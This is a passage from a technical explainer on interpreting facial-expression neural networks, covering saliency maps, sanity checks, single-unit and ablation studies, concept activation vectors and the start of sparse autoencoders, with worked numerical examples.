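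Other reasonable rules give different maps. Suppose a network scores a smile by its lower corner, and a lopsided smile raises the left corner by 1 and the right corner by 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the left corner. The Shapley value, a rule from economics that averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each corner half. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, min(x₁, x₂), as an example and call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

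### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the last layer of filters instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its activations should combine fairly abstract content with some information about position. In the example network, it consists of 256 grids A₁ to A₂₅₆, each 24 by 24. The program computes the slope of d for every activation, averages the slopes over the 576 positions of each grid to get one number αₖ per filter, and adds up the grids in those proportions:

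map = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₂₅₆A₂₅₆)

It then enlarges the 24 by 24 result to cover the photograph, usually with red for high values. Because ReLU removes negative values, a region without colour may be irrelevant, or it may be evidence for sad. Running the method again on −d would show the evidence for sad. (Selvaraju and colleagues use the score of one label instead of d. With two labels, d is the better choice, because a region can also make the answer happy by lowering the sad score.)

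Enlarging the map ignores the fact that each activation depends on more than the pixels directly beneath it. In the example network, one cell of the map covers 4 by 4 pixels, but its activation depends on a patch of 32 by 32, 64 times the area. A cell on the lip corner may therefore be red because of pixels on the cheek.

The mismatch gets worse in deeper networks. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) traced which pixels influence single positions in the last grid of several networks. Their face networks identify people rather than label expressions, but the filters and grids work the same way. In a shallow network, each position depended mainly on a fixed local area. In two deeper ones, positions at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face, so a red forehead on the map could result from something near the nose.

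Averaging the slopes can also hide a filter that affects d. Suppose a filter responds to dark horizontal lines, and its activation raises d in the two lower quarters of the picture but lowers d by the same amount in the two upper quarters. The example network can learn this because it keeps the four quarters separate. The four slopes then average to zero, so the filter contributes nothing to the map.

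Zhang and Günther's results suggest that this matters in practice. They deleted pixels in each map's order of importance and measured how well the network still matched faces, using a summary score that is lower when the map ranks the important pixels earlier. With their deepest network and faces half covered by scarves, Grad-CAM scored 69.5. A variant that skips the averaging scored 59.1, and their own method, which nudges pixels step by step to change the output and maps the nudges, scored 55.1. Zhang and Günther were comparing their own method with others, but the gap between the two versions of Grad-CAM doesn't depend on that method.

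### Occlusion and LIME

In occlusion, the program covers a patch of the photograph, runs the network again and records how far d falls, without using slopes. With a 16-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time, this takes 121 extra runs of the example network. The colour at each position shows the fall in d, but readers have to check the key because colour schemes vary. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence in the Grad-CAM maps and blue marks it in the occlusion maps beside them.

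LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers many regions at once. It first divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, perhaps 30 of them. It then makes about 1,000 copies of the photograph, blacks out a random selection of patches in each, and runs the network on every copy. Finally, it fits a simple formula to the results:

d ≈ c + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₃₀s₃₀

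Here sⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if it is black. The map colours each patch by its β, the average amount that showing the patch adds to d. The fit normally gives more weight to copies close to the original.

Both methods run the network on pictures unlike any in its training data. Zhang and Günther note that a black square adds sharp edges, which may count as evidence for some label, while blurring a region may remove too little because modern networks handle blur well. A black bar across the mouth puts a light strip directly above a dark one, and some first-layer filters may respond to that same pattern at the line between closed lips. Part of any change in d may therefore come from the bar itself rather than from hiding the mouth.

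### One map for two rules

A small example shows what these methods can miss even when they work exactly as intended. Let m stand for raised mouth corners and t for visible teeth. Both are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Their joint contribution to d is z, and the network might compute it by either of two rules:

both needed: z = ReLU(m + t − 1)

either suffices: z = m + t − ReLU(m + t − 1)

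When both cues are present, z is 1 under either rule. On the straight path from baseline to photograph, m and t rise together. Under the first rule, z stays at zero for the first half of the path and then rises with a slope of 1 for each cue. Under the second, the slope for each cue is 1 for the first half and zero afterwards. Each cue's average slope is 0.5 under both rules, so integrated gradients gives each cue 0.5.

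| | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| z with both cues | 1 | 1 |
| z without raised corners | 0 | 1 |
| z without visible teeth | 0 | 1 |
| z without either | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients (m, t) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, all four versions weighted equally (m, t) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Plain gradient (m, t) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Taking more steps along the path would not help. If the shares must add up to 1 and the two cues are interchangeable, each cue has to get half under either rule. But the rules give different results for the same face with its lips closed over the teeth: z falls by 1 under the first rule and stays the same under the second, because there the raised corners are enough.

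The plain gradient does differ between the two rules, but under the second rule it is zero for both cues that produced the answer. Removing one cue at a time has the same flaw, because the remaining cue still produces the answer. LIME's usual weighting would move its values above 0.5 for the first rule and below 0.5 for the second, by an amount that depends on a setting the user chooses.

The designers can tell which rule the network uses with three extra runs, removing each cue separately and then both together. But this works only if they already know the two cues and can remove one without the other. In a photograph, both cues are in the mouth, so a square large enough to cover the mouth removes both, and z falls by 1 under either rule. Testing every combination of LIME's 30 patches would take about a billion runs.

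### Twelve networks and the regions Ekman described

*Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of such maps with the regions that matter in theory. The researchers trained twelve networks, nine general image classifiers and three designed for expressions, on five combined datasets of mostly posed faces with six labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They trained each network five times on different splits of the data. Eleven networks reached between 80% and 84% accuracy, and the twelfth, ResNet50, reached 74%.

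For each trained copy, the researchers took 100 photographs per predicted label and made a LIME map of each. Because faces differ in shape, the researchers located landmarks such as the eye and lip corners and warped every map onto one standard face. They then averaged the warped maps to get one picture for each network and expression, 72 in all. They divided each picture into "important" and "not important" areas and compared it with a mask built from the action units (AUs) that Friesen and Ekman associate with the expression. For happiness, these are AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (raised lip corners). For sadness, they are AU1 and AU4, which move the brows, and AU15 (lowered lip corners).

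The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the area the map and the mask share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Precision is the share of the map's important area that lies inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the map covers.

| | Happiness | Sadness | All six expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 0.1949 | 0.2266 | 0.2476 |
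| Best network | 0.2845 (ResNet50) | 0.3119 (ResNet50) | 0.3128 (InceptionV3) |
| Worst network | 0.0988 (WeiNet) | 0.1163 (MobileNetV3) | 0.2086 (AlexNet) |
| Mean precision | 0.3436 | 0.4344 | 0.4120 |
| Mean recall | 0.3067 | 0.3229 | 0.3819 |

The happiness map, averaged over all the networks, centres on the mouth, while the sadness map spreads over the mouth, the nose and the space between them. The deeper networks, which had first learned to label objects, gave weight to the mouth for every expression. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks' processing has little in common with human perception.

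The low scores don't show that the networks use different parts of the face than people do. The masks mark where the face moves according to a coding system, not where people look or which parts they need to see to recognise a smile. A person who recognises happiness mainly from the teeth might score badly too. The paper calls the networks' handling of happiness human-like because the maps focus on the mouth, yet happiness has the second-lowest IoU of the six emotions.

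LIME may also lower the scores. Each of its 30 patches covers about 3% of the picture, which is large compared with a lip corner, and averaging over hundreds of faces blurs the result further. The scores also depend on the cut-off between important and unimportant areas. IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how large the areas are. Two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of a picture have an expected IoU of about 0.25, which is roughly the study's average.

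Comparisons between the networks are more reliable, because the masks and the method were the same for all of them. ResNet50's happiness score is nearly three times WeiNet's, so the networks probably rely on different parts of the face. But closer agreement with the masks did not go with higher accuracy. ResNet50 had the best overlap for both happiness and sadness but was the least accurate of the twelve. WeiNet is the closest to the example network in size and design, with 1.7 million weights and no earlier training on objects. Its happiness maps highlighted the forehead as well as the mouth, which nobody could have predicted from the code.

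### Maps of networks with scrambled weights

Comparing a map with masks tests whether it looks right to a person, but a faithful map must also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until all were random. If the map of a photograph stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Their networks labelled objects, clothing and handwritten digits, not faces.

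The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that also discards negative slopes at every ReLU on the way back, and it produces especially crisp pictures. Its maps hardly changed when random values replaced the network's weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning anything.

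The results for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers drew the maps. When the maps showed only absolute values, the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. When the maps kept the positive and negative signs, their similarity to the original map disappeared almost at once. On a face, the same multiplication would tend to highlight the eyes, nostrils and lips even in an untrained network, and a viewer could easily mistake that for a sensible explanation.

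*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task can decide the result of these tests. A digit is the only object in its picture, so the correct map of a trained network and the map of a random one may both highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to the digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and passed the test. A cropped and aligned face is much like a single digit, so a face classifier would be a poor subject for the original test.

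Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. First, the usual similarity score favours noisy maps, because two maps of random speckles have nothing in common and so pass the test easily. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. If those lower layers do not respond to a plain background, no network built on them will either, so a faithful map should keep that part unchanged. When the researchers covered regions in the order given by each map, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

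The objection about lower layers is much weaker when every layer is random, and even then guided backpropagation's maps barely changed in the 2018 experiments. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies to that case. Neither paper disputes that a map must depend on the network. The tests can give a designer reason to suspect a method, but passing them is weak evidence that its maps are right. Tests that plant a known cue in the training photographs are more demanding, because they fix the correct answer in advance.

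### What a share of the answer cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on integrated gradients and on SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value. Suppose a designer wants to know how d changes when a cue gets slightly stronger. If m is the cue's strength, one network might compute f(m) = m, and another f(m) = min(3m, 2 − m). Both functions equal 0 at the baseline m = 0 and 1 at the photograph's value m = 1, so by completeness the cue's share is exactly 1 in both networks. But when m rises to 1.1, the first function rises to 1.1 and the second falls to 0.9.

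The theorem extends this to any method that is complete and linear, provided two conditions hold. Linear here means that when a function is a sum of separate parts, one for each input, the method gives each input the share its own part would get alone. The first condition is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline lies at least partly outside the small range that the question is about. The second is that the set of functions under consideration is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with simple straight pieces further away. Bilodeau and colleagues consider both conditions mild for neural networks.

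Under these conditions, take any two behaviours near the photograph, such as "d rises" and "d falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the share alone. Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour holds, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both and reaches this limit exactly, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

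This statement is about the worst case over a large set of functions, so training may still favour functions for which the shares are a good guide. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, whose values need not add up to the change in d. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient gives the correct answer for small enough changes, and most methods are reliable when the network is a simple weighted sum.

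Their experiments suggest that the methods are also unreliable on trained networks. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. On image data, integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient did about as well as guessing. These were general image-classification tasks, and each test changed a single pixel, which has very little influence alone. A map may be better at predicting the effect of changing a whole mouth, though the theorem also covers groups of pixels.

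Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the network many times to answer it. A designer who wants to know whether whiter teeth raise d can whiten the teeth in the photograph and compute d again. Researchers have used image generators to do the same with properties that are harder to edit by hand.

### A bright patch over the mouth

Suppose that for a photograph of a smiling woman, all these methods produce maps that are red over the mouth and blank elsewhere. Covering the mouth lowers d from 3 to −1, so the label changes to sad. The designers then have good evidence that this network needed something in that region to label this photograph happy.

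The evidence fits at least four different networks. One responds to the upward curve of the lips, which is the cue that defines AU12. Another responds to the white strip of teeth, and a third to the shadow beneath the lower lip, which may depend on the lighting as much as on the expression. A fourth responds to lipstick, because the women in its training photographs happened to wear it more often when they smiled.

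A sharper map would not distinguish the networks, because the greatest contrast in the region is along the edge where the lips meet the teeth, and those pixels belong to the teeth, the curve and the lipstick at once. If the woman closed her lips and kept smiling, the first network's d might fall sharply while the second's barely changed. If she wiped off the lipstick, only the fourth network should change its answer.

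## What single units in the network respond to

To find out whether a network relies on the curve of the lips, the teeth, a shadow or lipstick, designers can try to name what its units respond to. Most studies of this kind examine the last layer of filters, which has 256 in the example network.

### Three ways to describe a filter

The simplest way to find out what a filter responds to is to collect the photographs that activate it most. The program runs every training photograph through the network, records the largest activation in the filter's grid, and prints the ten photographs with the highest values. If all ten show broad grins, the filter probably responds to something in a broad grin. The position of the largest activation narrows the search to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in each photograph.

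Another way, called feature visualisation, is to synthesise an image that excites the filter. The program starts from a grey image x and computes the slope of the filter's activation a for every pixel. It then changes the pixels a little in the direction that raises a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats the step a few hundred times while keeping the overall contrast fixed. For a first-layer filter, the result is known in advance, because the 5 by 5 patch that gives the highest weighted sum at a given contrast is a copy of the filter's 25 weights. The results for filters in higher layers can't be read directly from their weights, because their input has already passed through other filters.

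The designers can also compare a unit's activations with properties that people have labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They linked units to properties such as colours, materials, parts and objects by checking whether the region where a unit is active matches the region where people see the property. Teotia, Lapedriza and Ostadabbas (2021) adapted the idea to face networks in *Interpreting Face Inference Models using Hierarchical Network Dissection*, using a "Face Dictionary" of facial concepts with sample images for each.

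A dictionary can only return names that someone put into it, and many of those names may fit no unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the network dissection dataset matched any unit. Newer systems avoid the fixed list by having a model that can describe pictures write a label based on the unit's top images.

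A written description of what a filter responds to still needs to be tested on photographs outside the top ten. Suppose 400 of 1,000 new photographs show teeth, and a filter is strongly active on 40 of them and on no others. The description "visible teeth" fits all of the filter's top images, but it wrongly predicts that the filter will be active on the other 360 photographs that show teeth. The filter might respond only to teeth lit from the left.

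### Filters that match action units

Khorrami and colleagues used top images and labels together on the networks they had trained on CK+ and on the 4,178 labelled photographs in the Toronto Face Dataset. For each filter in the third layer, they found the ten training photographs that activated it most strongly. They then set all but the strongest activation to zero and worked back to the pixels to draw the pattern responsible.

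The researchers displayed ten of the 256 filters for each collection. On the Toronto photographs, the patterns of three filters looked to them like AU12 (raised lip corners), AU4 (lowered brows) and AU15 (lowered lip corners). On CK+, three filters seemed to show AU12, one a wrinkled nose and one a mouth stretched open.

The drawings call for some caution because the researchers made them with guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' test with random weights. A crisp outline of a mouth may come more from the photograph than from the filter. The choice of the ten photographs depends on the filter, but CK+ supplies three similar frames from the end of each sequence, so the ten may show only four different expressions.

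CK+ also records which action units occur in each sequence, and the researchers used these labels for what they call a preliminary experiment. For one filter and one action unit, they made a histogram of the filter's largest activations on faces with the action unit and another on faces without it. They then measured how far apart the two were with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ q · ln(q / r)

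The sum runs over the bars of the histograms, where q is the share of faces with the action unit that fall in a bar and r is the share of faces without it. An invented filter with three bars shows how it works:

| Largest activation | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with AU12 (q) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Faces without AU12 (r) | 70% | 20% | 10% |

D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.00. Two identical histograms would give 0.

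Khorrami and colleagues computed D for every action unit and matched each displayed filter with the action unit that scored highest. AU12 scored highest for three of the ten filters, the same three whose patterns had looked like AU12. The other seven matched parted lips, a wrinkled nose, raised upper eyelids, a raised chin, pressed lips, a stretched mouth and raised inner brows. In most cases the matched action unit fitted the part of the face in the drawing. None of the ten filters matched AU15, the movement most specific to a sad mouth.

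This is good evidence that some filters carry information about facial movements that nobody labelled during training, but it doesn't cover the other 246 filters. The test also matches every filter to an action unit, because some action unit always has the largest D. D doesn't show the direction of the difference either. If the two rows of the table were swapped, so that the filter responded less to smiling faces, D would be 1.10.

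Breuer and Kimmel (2017), in *Deep Learning Perspective on the Origin of Facial Expressions*, examined more filters in a nearly identical network. They reported that about 60 of 256 filters were active. Most of the others were "dead", meaning that they produced no effective output for any photograph. They matched a filter with an action unit only if all its top photographs in CK+ showed that action unit, and 43 of 50 active filters met this criterion.

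The 43 matches are less impressive than they look because action units occur together and go with particular expressions. Khorrami and colleagues note that AU12 almost always accompanies a smile, and that people often show their teeth when smiling. A filter whose top photographs are all happy faces will therefore match AU12 whether it responds to the lip corners, the teeth or the raised cheeks. *Facial Expression Recognition Research Based on Deep Learning* (2019) goes further and treats a filter as a detector for an action unit if it separates faces with that unit from faces without it better than any other filter does. But some filter has to separate them best, even if it responds to something else in the same faces.

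CK+ could help separate these possibilities. A filter for lip corners should respond to closed-lip smiles (AU12 without parted lips), while a filter for teeth should respond to bared teeth without a smile. Computer-rendered faces allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change one action unit at a time. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* reports that the "happy" output units of its networks responded more strongly as AU12 alone increased.

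### What a synthesised image leaves open

Synthesised images can show that a unit responds to cues its name doesn't suggest. *Modeling Spatial and Temporal Cues for Multi-label Facial Action Unit Detection* (2016) describes a network trained to detect action units directly, so each output unit is meant to detect a known action unit. The image synthesised for AU6, the cheek raiser, has the expected raised cheeks and narrowed eyes. It also has a slight "o" shape at the mouth, which the paper attributes to AU6 often occurring with AU12 in spontaneous smiles.

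The synthesised image doesn't show how much the mouth matters. The unit might respond almost as strongly to the cheeks alone, or it might barely respond to them. The image is one input at which the activation is high, and many different functions can have a high value at that input.

It may also show something that never affects a real photograph. Suppose a filter computes

a = max(0, c) + 10 · max(0, s − 5)

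where c is the upward curve of the lips and s is the strength of a fine stripe pattern. If s never exceeds 1 in a photograph, the second term is always zero and the filter is purely a detector of curved lips. But the synthesis program can make s as large as the contrast limit allows, and it may return an image full of stripes. Designers can restrict the program to natural-looking images, but then part of what they see comes from the restriction.

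### Units that respond to expressions without training on them

A network can contain units that respond to facial expressions without being trained to recognise them. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, studied VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people. They showed it 624 photographs of 104 people making six expressions each and recorded the 100,352 activations in its last layer of filters, counting each position of a filter as a separate unit.

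The researchers classed a unit as expression-selective if its activation differed between expressions (p ≤ 0.01) but not between people (p > 0.01). They searched for such units in VGG-Face, in a network of almost the same design trained to label objects, and in an untrained copy of VGG-Face with random weights. To test whether the selected units could be used to identify expressions, they trained a simple classifier on the units' activations for the 624 photographs and tested it on 4,800 photographs from AffectNet.

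| Network | Expression-selective units | Accuracy on AffectNet, six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to recognise people | 1,259 (1.25%) | 29.56% |
| Trained to label objects | 835 (0.83%) | 23.33% |
| Untrained | 644 (0.64%) | 21.60% |

Guessing would give 16.67%, and human participants scored 46.76% on the same photographs.

The counts alone are weak evidence, because at a threshold of 0.01, about 1,000 of the 100,352 units would pass the expression test by chance even if none responded to expressions. The identity requirement lowers that number by an unknown amount. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they come from new photographs of other people. On posed photographs from a different collection, the units from the network trained on people were much more accurate, at 67.91%.

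Only that network's units made mistakes like people's, such as confusing fear with surprise. The researchers also blended pairs of expressions, including happiness and sadness, in 201 steps. The classifier based on these units switched fairly abruptly from one label to the other, as human observers do, while those based on the other two networks mostly changed gradually. Training on faces therefore seems to have made the responses more like people's, although a weaker ability to tell expressions apart was present without any training.

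Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, examined whole layers instead of selected units and found a compatible result. In networks trained only to recognise people, a simple classifier labelled expressions more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones.

### Face units in untrained networks

A network with random weights can contain units that look like face detectors. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) filled the filters of AlexNet, an early object classifier, with random numbers and compared its responses to faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Across 100 such networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last filter layer responded significantly more to faces (p < 0.001), compared with the roughly 43 that would pass that threshold by chance.

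The face-selective units also responded more to faces that had not been used to select them than to other objects, and less to faces with shuffled parts than to intact faces. A classifier using only these units detected faces about as well as one using the whole layer, and better than one using the same number of unselective units. Images the researchers synthesised for the face-selective units had a face-like arrangement.

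Baek and colleagues attribute the face-selective units to the simple layout that faces share. A layer of random filters computes thousands of combinations of light and dark patches, and a few happen to fit that layout. Of 1,000 object categories, 39 also had selective units, and categories whose pictures produced more tightly grouped activations tended to have more of them. Training on pictures that included faces reduced the number of face-selective units but made them more selective.

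An untrained network is therefore a necessary control for any claim that training built a detector, and Khorrami and colleagues did not include one in their test. If some filters already matched AU12 best before training, when the network's weights were random, the three AU12 filters would be weaker evidence of what training did. Comparing D before and after training would show how much the match had improved.

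The untrained networks also show that a unit can respond to a property without affecting any answer, because they had no trained output until the researchers attached a classifier. In a finished happy-or-sad network, a filter may track the lip corners closely even though the weights leading from it to d are close to zero.

### Switching units off

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* makes the same criticism of feature visualisation and network dissection, and calls for ablation studies, in which the designers switch off part of the network and see what changes. To ablate a filter in the example network, the program sets all 576 activations in its grid to zero and recomputes d. If d falls from 3 to 2.2, the filter contributed 0.8 to this answer, given the rest of the network.

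In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) tested groups of filters in a network that had learned to label objects. Their test images were pleasant, neutral and unpleasant scenes, not facial expressions. They called a filter selective for an emotion if it responded most to that emotion in each of two separate picture collections. They then gave the network a new output layer, trained it to recognise one emotion at a time, and set the matching filters to zero, one layer at a time.

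In one of the two collections, removing the filters for unpleasant pictures cut the F1 score for recognising them from 0.62 to 0.13. For pleasant pictures, it fell from 0.70 to 0.56. These were the largest falls in any layer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen filters changed almost nothing, so the selective filters mattered to the output.

It is harder to tell how the removed filters mattered. If they all raised the "unpleasant" score, removing them would lower it for every picture, and the network would rarely give that answer. The F1 score could fall sharply even if the remaining filters still separated the pictures well. Readjusting the output bias after the ablation would show whether the network had lost information.

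A similar experiment on Khorrami and colleagues' network would set the three AU12 filters to zero and compare the effect with that of zeroing three others. The comparison filters should be about as active as the AU12 filters. If 196 of the 256 filters were dead, as Breuer and Kimmel's figures suggest for their network, three filters chosen at random would all be dead about 45% of the time. Removing them would change nothing, so the AU12 filters would look special whatever they did.

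### Why removing one unit may change little

Removing a single filter can leave d unchanged even when the network uses that filter. Suppose one filter detects raised lip corners, another detects visible teeth, and either feature is enough for the network to answer "happy". For a broad grin, which shows both features, d would stay the same until both filters were removed. To discover this, the designers would have to remove the right pair of filters, and the third layer has 32,640 possible pairs.

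The training code also discourages the network from relying on any single hidden unit. It uses dropout, which turns off hidden units at random during training, so a network that relied on one of them would often be wrong. The designers added dropout to improve accuracy, but it also makes single-unit ablations less informative.

A network can make up for a missing unit with units that are not copies of it. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) tested how many of the 512 units near the top of a face network were necessary to tell 3,531 people apart, by keeping random subsets and discarding the rest. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the network scores two photographs of the same person as more similar than two photographs of different people. Random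 guessing would give 0.5.

| Units kept | 512 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | about 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The units' activations were nearly unrelated to each other, with 95% of the correlations between pairs below 0.17 in absolute value. Each unit therefore supplied different evidence about who the person was, and a few units were enough to identify them. Removing any one unit would barely affect the score, even if that unit carried useful evidence.

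Other properties were less robust, so whether a unit is needed depends on what the network's output is used to determine. With all 512 units, a simple formula could estimate the angle of the head to within 7.35 degrees on average, but with 32 units it did no better than chance.

### Units that respond to several things

Parde and colleagues also found that the units did not specialise. Differences between people accounted for 69.1% of the variation in an average unit's activation, but 71.5% of the units also differed significantly between men and women, and 54.7% varied with the angle of the head. On average, gender explained only 0.45% of a unit's variation and head angle only 0.20%. The whole set of units still classified gender correctly 91.1% of the time, though a designer who checked them one at a time would not find a gender unit.

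A unit can also respond to things with no obvious connection, as expected from superposition. Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 5 for raised lip corners and 3 for a hand against the cheek, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to d. The ten photographs that activate it most would all show smiles, and a person or a model asked to describe them would reasonably write "smile". Suppose also that a sad face would have a d of −1 without this unit. If the person rests a cheek on one hand, the unit adds 1.2, which raises d to 0.2, and the network answers happy.

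## Concept directions and sparse features

A hidden unit that responds to both smiles and hands is ambiguous when the designers read it alone, but combining it with another unit can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the first unit has an activation of 5 for a smile, 3 for a hand against the cheek, and 8 for both, while a second unit has activations of 0, 3, and 3. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 5 for a smile, 0 for a hand, and 5 for both. The difference stands for the smile, although neither unit does on its own. A list of multipliers, one for each unit (here 1 and −1), is a direction in the space of activations, and a direction that stands for a property is a concept direction.

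In the example network's hidden layer, a concept direction consists of 300 multipliers. Designers can pick a property and look for the direction that goes with it. They can also search the activations for recurring patterns and then work out what they mean.

### Directions for a chosen concept

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) starts from a property that the user chooses. To test visible teeth, the designers of the example network would collect photographs of faces with and without visible teeth. Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 pictures from a search engine for some concepts. The program runs the photographs through the network and records the activations in one layer, for instance the 1,024 numbers that remain after quadrant pooling. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector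 (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the faces with teeth.

In an invented example with two activations instead of 1,024, faces with visible teeth have average activations of (5, 4), and faces without visible teeth have (1, 1). The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives (4, 3). Scaled to a length of 1, the CAV is v = (0.8, 0.6).

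Backpropagation gives the slope of d for each activation, and the slope along the CAV is

S = v₁ · ∂d/∂a₁ + v₂ · ∂d/∂a₂

If S is positive, pushing the activations slightly towards "visible teeth" raises d. The TCAV score, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is the share of happy photographs for which S is positive. For five invented happy faces:

| Face | Slope for a₁ | Slope for a₂ | S |
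|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| D | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.16 |

S is positive for four of the five, so the TCAV score is 0.8. (Kim and colleagues use the score of a single label instead of d.)

The TCAV score is more informative when computed on the 1,024 numbers before the hidden units than on the 300 hidden units themselves. In the hidden units, S would be the same for every photograph, because d is a fixed weighted sum of those units. The score would then be 0 or 1 for almost any direction, including a meaningless one. In the 1,024 numbers, the slopes differ between photographs because different photographs switch on different hidden units.

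Any two groups of photographs produce a CAV, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In networks that label objects, the results confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, although neither concept was among the networks' labels.

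*Interpretability for Multimodal Emotion Recognition using Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) applies the method to networks that combine faces, voices and words. Its facial concept contrasts strong expressions with a neutral face. This concept is too broad to separate teeth from lip corners, since both change between a neutral face and a grin.

### Where TCAV scores mislead

The TCAV score counts face D, whose S is 0.04, as much as face A, whose S is 0.46. Suppose a new sample of photographs gives a CAV of (0.96, 0.28), about 21 degrees from the old one. S for face D becomes −0.04 and the TCAV score drops to 0.6, although the network has not changed. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that this all-or-nothing count can give the scores a large variance. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that a CAV depends on the random choice of examples and on randomness in training the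 linear classifier.

For faces, a more serious problem is that visible teeth and raised lip corners often occur together. Suppose one activation is 1 when teeth are visible, another is 1 when the lip corners are raised, both are 0 otherwise, and d depends only on the second. If the lip corners are raised in 80% of the photographs with teeth but only 20% of those without, the average activations of the two groups differ by (1, 0.6). The direction for teeth therefore points partly toward raised lip corners. Because d rises along this direction in every photograph, the TCAV score for teeth is 1, even though teeth have no effect on d.

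Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this problem entanglement. In the skin cancer classifier they examined, entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of counterexamples could substantially change what a CAV meant. In the invented case, the designers could fix the problem by choosing both groups so that equal shares have raised lip corners, which would require photographs of people who bare their teeth without smiling. The difference would then become (1, 0), and S would be zero. The designers could also use what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, which separates two related concepts, such as broad grins and closed-lip smiles.

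Nicolson and colleagues also found that CAVs from different layers are not interchangeable, and that a CAV can depend on where in the picture the concept appears. The example network keeps the four quarters of the picture separate, so a CAV fitted to upright, centred faces represents teeth in the lower half of the picture and may not work for a face near the top edge.

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that TCAV finds correlations and cannot show that a concept drives a decision. This is only partly fair, because S gives the effect on d of moving the activations slightly along the CAV. The correlation is between the CAV and the word "teeth". But S describes only tiny changes, so it can miss a cue on a plateau, as the plain gradient does.

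### Features without a list of concepts

TCAV can reveal a reliance on lipstick only if someone thinks to test for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. For the third layer of the example network, its input x would be the 256 activations at one position of one photograph. Ten thousand photographs would supply 5.76 million such inputs.

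The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

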